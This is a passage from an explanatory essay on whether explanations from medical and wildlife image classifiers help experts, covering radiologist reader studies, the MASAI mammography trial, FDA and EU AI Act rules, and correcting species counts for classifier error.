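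In a more recent experiment, written reasoning seemed to help radiologists most. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older multimodal model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those working alone by 12.2 percentage points, than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation by 7.2, and than those given a list by 9.7.

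The formats also differed in how often GPT-4 was right, as the table shows. For the list, the figures refer to its first diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists who followed a correct diagnosis | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

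The ranges cover cases where the explanation was correct or incorrect. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. Radiologists who saw it rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Part of the benefit probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned in steps. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. But among cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, with its group scoring 94.0% and the list group 95.8%.

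Errors in the step-by-step explanation hardly seemed to affect whether radiologists followed a correct diagnosis. They followed it 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time when it wasn't. They either overlooked the errors or reached the diagnosis without needing the explanation.

The lists did the most damage. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so people stop thinking of a sixth. A short list of reasons might have a similar effect. A radiologist who reads five concepts may well assume that the classifier used no others.

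Studies of newer models that write out their reasoning rely more on readers' impressions. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists received either a list of predicted abnormalities or the model's full reasoning. One radiologist had overlooked a shifted windpipe that the model pointed out. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that a similar model for CT scans cut the average time for reading a scan and writing the report from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. Readers could copy and edit the model's draft, so the time saved doesn't show that its reasoning was useful.

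In both studies, radiologists reported whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions. People can't reliably judge that, as the physicians in the box experiment showed. The CT readers also gave a low average rating, 2.60, to the statement that the AI had found something they had missed, and explained that they hadn't missed anything. Only an independent check, such as a biopsy or a later scan, could show whether they were right. *NV-Reason-CT* treats the ratings as preliminary and leaves accuracy and safety to separate tests.

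### How radiologists justify a reading

A heatmap or a list of concepts is very different from what one radiologist tells another. Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, recorded seven attending radiologists and six residents explaining chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients. Before each X-ray, the researchers told the participant whether to explain it to an attending radiologist, a resident or a medical student.

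When explaining an image, the speaker usually pointed out a region ("this blob"), gave it a technical name such as "ground-glass opacity", and then inferred a disease, sometimes suggesting what to do next. At any point, the speaker could also express doubt, offer alternative readings or give advice on how to read an X-ray. A heatmap covers only the first step, pointing out a region. If it marks the correct organ, the reader may fill in the rest and mistake the location for a reason.

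Explanations averaged 110 words for attending radiologists, 151 for residents and 280 for students. Speakers rarely told an attending radiologist how to recognise a finding (0.23 times per explanation, compared with 1.85 for students), because they could assume that the listener already knew. A brief explanation suits a busy expert only if the expert has that knowledge. When the evidence is unfamiliar, even an experienced radiologist doesn't have it yet and is in the same position as a student.

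The second step may also be impossible because people may have no name for the evidence. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, acknowledge that evidence informative to a machine may mean nothing to people, but they still recommend modelling AI explanations on human reasoning. That is good advice when the classifier and the radiologist use the same signs. For a superhuman classifier, it could produce a coherent explanation from region to finding to disease that omits the texture that made the classifier flag the image.

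### Overruling correct advice

Experts tend to trust explanations that look familiar. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried three types of explanation for an AI system that determines how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted the type that resembled clinical reasoning, while an abstract type often reduced their trust. Losing trust may be sensible when an abstract explanation exposes real errors, but a correct answer based on unfamiliar evidence will look just as strange.

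In the earlier screening example, the classifier finds the 70 cancers that the experts find and 15 more. Suppose the explanation shows a familiar sign for only 3 of the 15, and the radiologists accept only those 3 along with the 70. They have accepted 73 of the classifier's 85 correct alarms, or 86%, which would look like healthy reliance in a reader study. But they still miss 12 of the 15 additional cancers that were the reason for using the classifier.

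Most of the experiments in this section couldn't have detected this. In the studies by Prinster's and Kayser's teams, radiologists decided which advice was correct, so every correct answer depended on something radiologists could see. Spitzer and colleagues took their cases from a medical journal's image quiz, which supplied the answers. In that study, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. Those radiologists would have done better on average by copying it, even though they corrected some of its errors.

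A better reader study would include cases that the classifier gets right and unaided experts get wrong, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or follow-up, and would report separately how much experts rely on the classifier in those cases. It would also include false alarms with equally strange explanations, because otherwise experts would do best by accepting every finding with a strange explanation.

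Species identification needs the same kind of test. Kayser and colleagues cite studies in which people classified birds with help from AI that came with explanations, including Kim and colleagues' (2022) comparison of several explanation methods and Morrison and colleagues' (2024) test of written explanations. Volunteers who record wildlife may have the opposite problem to radiologists, because many know far fewer species than the classifier does and can't easily challenge a fluent description. If the description mentions "yellow legs" and the bird has them, a volunteer may accept the name without knowing that a related species has yellow legs too.

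### Choosing what to show

Developers can make an explanation less misleading, without making it much longer, by attaching uncertainty to a particular step. Kaufman and Kirsh point out that doubt about whether a finding is real has different consequences from doubt about what it means, and a single figure such as "90% COVID-19" does not distinguish the two. Readers can also respond differently to the same figure. In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, boxes around correct findings helped radiologists only when the stated confidence was low, and helped other physicians only when it was high.

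Radiologists still followed GPT-4's wrong first choice when they were shown a bare list of alternatives, so developers should probably include the evidence for and against each one. They can also show text and a heatmap together. In Kayser's study, when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, people shown both were 7.1 points more accurate than people shown text alone.

The explanation should also state what it omits. A message could show separately how much the named signs and the unnamed evidence contributed, as a concept bottleneck model with extra values can. It could also show how often alarms based mainly on unnamed texture were correct in earlier patients. A radiologist can't confirm the texture by looking, so that record is a better reason to order another test than a heatmap is.

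Such a message is more honest, but it may not work. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people corrected fewer errors in the advice when it was split by type of input, even though the split gave them more detail. Developers would need to test the message both on cancers that only the classifier finds and on false alarms that look just like them.

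## Deciding whether to deploy

Before using a classifier, a hospital needs to know whether it works on that hospital's patients and whether care improves when staff use it. Explanations provide almost no evidence about either, however convincing they look. The hospital also needs to know where the classifier is likely to fail and how to investigate and limit the failures, and explanations can help with both.

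### What an explanation can contribute

Suppose developers test a pneumothorax classifier on X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, 80% of whom already have a chest drain. The classifier catches 95% of the cases with a drain and 45% of those without, so its overall sensitivity is 85%. In an emergency department, where almost nobody has a drain, its sensitivity would be about 45%. A heatmap that highlighted the drains would give the developers a reason to split their results by whether the patient had one. But the 45% figure comes from the split, which anyone who had already thought of the drains could make without a heatmap.

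Explanations can also help set limits on how a classifier is used. For example, a clinic that knew that DeepDerm responds to pink tints could allow such a classifier only on photographs from cameras with calibrated colour. After an error, developers can check whether the evidence for the correct answer failed to activate any of the network's features or whether other evidence outweighed it. They can then look for more images with the same problem.

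Even a very incomplete explanation can be useful here, because each of these uses ends in a test. Failing to find a shortcut is much weaker evidence than finding one. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that explanations may not reveal shortcuts that nobody already suspects, as Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) acknowledge in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. So an explanation can give a reviewer good grounds to stop a deployment, but a reassuring explanation is not grounds to approve one.

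### Whether good results are enough

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations cannot justify individual decisions, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to make a classifier safe. An explanation of how a model reached its answer isn't evidence that the answer is right. It helps a radiologist looking at one alarm only if correct alarms tend to have better explanations than false ones. At the original hospital in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmap placement separated true positives from false ones no better than guessing. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues (2021) add that explanations can give people a false sense of understanding the model, or "ersatz understanding".

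A related argument in medical ethics compares opaque classifiers with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials refuted the theory. On this view, a hospital that rejects an accurate classifier for a readable one that misses more cancers makes the same kind of mistake.

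Those who make the comparison would let hospitals use an opaque model only for the task on which researchers have tested it. Under this rule, a hospital could use the pneumonia model from the first section to predict deaths under ordinary care, but not to decide whom to send home.

This is a strong case against requiring an explanation for every classifier. But an aspirin tablet has the same composition in every hospital, while a classifier's input changes with the scanner and the patients. Developers also keep replacing the classifier. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography system. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. This update was an improvement, but a trial of the older version could not have shown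 that.

Critics of relying on validation alone also argue more broadly that testing covers only the conditions tested. Ten hospitals could all confirm the pneumothorax classifier's sensitivity of 85% if most of their patients had drains, and adding an eleventh would help only if it X-rayed patients before treating them. Developers can't test every condition, so they need some idea of what the classifier uses to decide which conditions to test. Careful testers would include untreated patients anyway, because every radiologist knows about drains, but nobody would think to test for a faint image-processing artefact without first examining the classifier.

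Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations while accepting that they only approximate a model's reasoning. They argue that an approximation can still give doctors a useful kind of understanding by helping them predict how the output will change with the input. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI system provided heatmaps than when it gave no explanation. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the system's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues also object to a double standard, since people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

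The lung lesion result is encouraging, but it may not extend to evidence that radiologists can't see. The comparison with human experts is fair, but it partly supports the other side, because people trust specialists largely for their training and record. Hatherley and colleagues themselves recommend adding "institutional explanations". These cover who designed the system, how they tried to avoid bias, how clinicians took part, how reliable the system is and where it is known to be weak, and a hospital can check much of this.

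Others take a middle position. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) proposes a minimum standard of explanation based on the risks of each clinical use, and *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* combines practical, incomplete explanations with thorough validation in real clinics. Almost everyone in the dispute wants more validation, but they disagree about whether a hospital should refuse an accurate, well-tested classifier only because nobody can explain it. If the classifier outperforms experts, the hospital usually shouldn't refuse it, as long as the hospital keeps to the tested use and monitors the results, because patients would otherwise lose a benefit that experts can't provide.

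### Breast screening

Breast screening is the best example of a deployment based on outcomes. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI system sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

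The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI support didn't raise this rate by more than 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes the detection rates and the change in workload reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

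| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its target. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

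The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because finding cancers that would never have caused harm also raises it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives $6.4/(6.4+1.55)=80.5\%$ for the AI group. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but left only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 1.2 must be cancers that would have been found later or would never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because they should find fewer cancers if AI mostly finds them earlier.

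MASAI doesn't show whether the marks on the mammograms helped, because it compared the whole AI-supported process with standard reading. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* gives some reason to doubt that they did. It looked back at 46 interval cancers and found that the AI system had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. A radiologist who checked one of those 11 marks and found nothing there could have dismissed the alarm even though the woman had cancer.

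ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, reduced this risk by not showing the AI's results to the radiologists during their readings. Any examination the AI scored above a preset threshold went to a consensus conference, even if both radiologists had judged it normal. Only the conference, not a single radiologist, could dismiss the AI's flag.

The latest proposals go further than MASAI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which Moshina and colleagues evaluated an AI system on 30,724 digital breast tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography) examinations. The system's AUC was 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers together. If radiologists read only the examinations it rated high-risk, their reading volume would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers it now finds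 at screening. In a programme that finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 16 missed cancers per 100,000 women screened.

Double reading means two readings per examination, so cutting readings by 70% leaves an average of 0.6 per examination. At least 40% of examinations would therefore have no human reader, and nobody would see an explanation of why the system had passed them. MASAI can't show that this is safe, because a radiologist read every mammogram in that trial. The Norwegian study was retrospective, so the proposal needs its own trial.

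In France, Tourasse and colleagues studied the reverse arrangement, in which AI rechecks mammograms that radiologists have classified as normal or benign. Every alarm therefore contradicts the radiologists' reading. An explanation that shows only familiar signs would be especially harmful here, because the radiologists have already looked for those signs and found nothing decisive.

Monitoring has to continue after a successful trial, and a hospital can't easily do it alone. A programme that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 35 interval cancers at MASAI's standard rate. A 20% rise would bring the count to 42, but chance alone often moves it by more than seven. The cancers can also take two years to appear. Programmes therefore need to pool their results and watch for faster signals, such as a sudden change in the share of high scores. Tracking the features inside the network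 might show what had changed in the images, but not whether the classifier had become less accurate.

### The rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic image classifiers as medical devices but has no general rule that they must explain individual answers. Radiology triage software explains almost nothing by definition. The FDA defines it as a device that moves urgent scans up the queue but provides no information from its image analysis "other than triage and notification".

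The FDA asks for other kinds of transparency. Its rule for triage software, in the Federal Register (2020), requires manufacturers to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs and main components, and how it affects clinical practice. Another 2020 rule, on radiology software, requires a detailed summary of the performance testing, with separate results for relevant confounders such as disease stage and imaging equipment. The separate results could expose the problem with chest drains, but only if the manufacturer included drains among the confounders. Draft guidance from January 2025 encourages labelling that explains what the AI does and its limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

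Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The manufacturer must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Authorisation therefore doesn't mean that a classifier has beaten experts or improved patients' outcomes in a trial. Manufacturers can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets them make specified updates without a new submission, so a hospital that has checked an explanation against one version should check it again after an update.

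Explanations affect the legal status of some software. Congress has excluded certain decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for their recommendations. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap won't exempt a classifier.

FDA last updated its public list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The list then had 1,614 entries, about 76% of them in radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). It had 1,451 a year earlier. None of the listed devices used generative AI (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). However, FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which can speed up development and review, to two products that draft chest X-ray reports,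 Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asked how to test such products before release and monitor them afterwards, and it took comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026).

FDA may reduce its checks on other radiology software before release. It received a petition to exempt several types, including triage and cancer detection software, from premarket notification under certain conditions, and published a notice on that exemption on 16 September 2026. Hospitals buying this software should check the notice, because they need to do more of their own testing when FDA reviews less in advance.

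### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Their instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that does not cover medical devices in general.

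None of these articles sets a test for faithfulness. A heatmap that looks sensible but misrepresents the classifier might seem to help with oversight, but it would make the doctor's decisions about when to override the classifier less reliable.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). In the meantime, EU medical device law applies, with its own requirements for clinical evidence and monitoring.

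### Counting animals with an imperfect classifier

Neither set of rules covers a typical wildlife classifier, so ecologists have to set their own standards. Bent and colleagues warn that failures that overall accuracy figures hide can affect estimates of abundance, distribution and habitat use. For example, in a made-up survey, cameras take 10,000 photographs a year of a rare species and a common lookalike, and the number of photographs of each is proportional to its population. The rare species appears in 1,000 photographs in the first year and 500 in the second.

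| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the rare species | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |
| Detections at a low confidence threshold (sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%) | 1,350 | 925 | −31% |
| Detections at a high threshold (sensitivity 60%, specificity 99.5%) | 645 | 348 | −46% |

At the low threshold, false alarms from the common species hide much of the decline. An agency that protects the habitat once a population has fallen by 40% would do nothing. The high threshold gives a better estimate of the trend, but it makes the species look about a third rarer than it was in the first year, which matters if funding depends on absolute numbers.

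Ecologists can correct for known errors. If $q$ is the share of photographs that the classifier labels as the rare species, $s$ its sensitivity and $c$ its specificity, the true share is

$$\pi=\frac{q-(1-c)}{s+c-1}$$

At the low threshold, this gives $(0.135-0.05)/0.85=0.10$ in the first year and $(0.0925-0.05)/0.85=0.05$ in the second, both of which are correct. But suppose the team moves its cameras to denser woodland in the second year and specificity falls to 90%. The classifier then makes 1,400 detections, 950 of them wrong. With the old error rates, the formula gives about 1,059 photographs of the rare species, so a population that has halved appears to have grown by 6%.

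If heatmaps had suggested that the classifier used open ground to recognise the common species, the ecologists would have had a reason to measure specificity again in the woodland. Bent and colleagues recommend comparing heatmaps across habitats and seasons, which is more likely to reveal such a pattern than looking at single images. Testing the classifier on a new random sample of labelled photographs would have revealed the problem even without heatmaps.

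The sample has to be large, though. With 500 labelled photographs of the common species, the 95% margin of error for a specificity of 90% is about 2.6 points. The corrected number of photographs of the rare species could be anywhere from about 180 to 800, a decline of 20% to 82%, so the agency still couldn't tell whether its 40% limit had been reached. With 5,000 labelled photographs, the range narrows to about 400 to 600, and the agency would know to act. Both ranges leave out any error in the sensitivity estimate, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

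Experts could instead check all 1,400 detections and discard the false ones, if they can tell the two species apart in a photograph. When the classifier is better than the experts at telling them apart, the team needs independent labels.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The table sets out the main claims that developers make for a classifier and how a reviewer might handle each one.

| Claim made for the classifier | Evidence required | What a simplified explanation may support | What should stop deployment |
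|---|---|---|---|
| It outperforms experts | Same task and images for both, with independent labels and external data | A choice of cases to study more closely | Labels that depend on the experts' own readings, or no advantage on external data |
| It uses real signs and not a shortcut | Results with and without each suspected cue, and a comparison with simple baselines | A list of suspected cues to test | Poor accuracy without a cue that many intended patients or sites will lack |
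| It will work here | A silent trial on local patients or sites with current equipment | A choice of subgroups and conditions to test | A serious drop in any group that will depend on it |
| It improves care | A randomised trial, or another prospective comparison of outcomes | None of the claim itself | Harm beyond a limit set in advance, or a planned use that differs from the tested one |
| Its explanation shows why it flagged an image | Edits to the named evidence, and agreement on cases that only the classifier gets right | The claim that the named evidence contributed | Staff must rely on the explanation, and it fails these tests |
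| Staff will catch its mistakes | A reader study with wrong advice and with correct findings that experts miss | Closer checks of familiar signs | Staff accept most wrong advice or reject most of the additional correct findings |
| It will stay accurate | Tests of each new version, and pooled monitoring of outcomes | Ideas about what has changed | No monitoring plan, or updates without notice |
| Its counts can guide conservation | Error rates from current sites and seasons, carried through to the final estimate | A choice of habitats and backgrounds to sample | A decision that would change within the plausible range of error rates |
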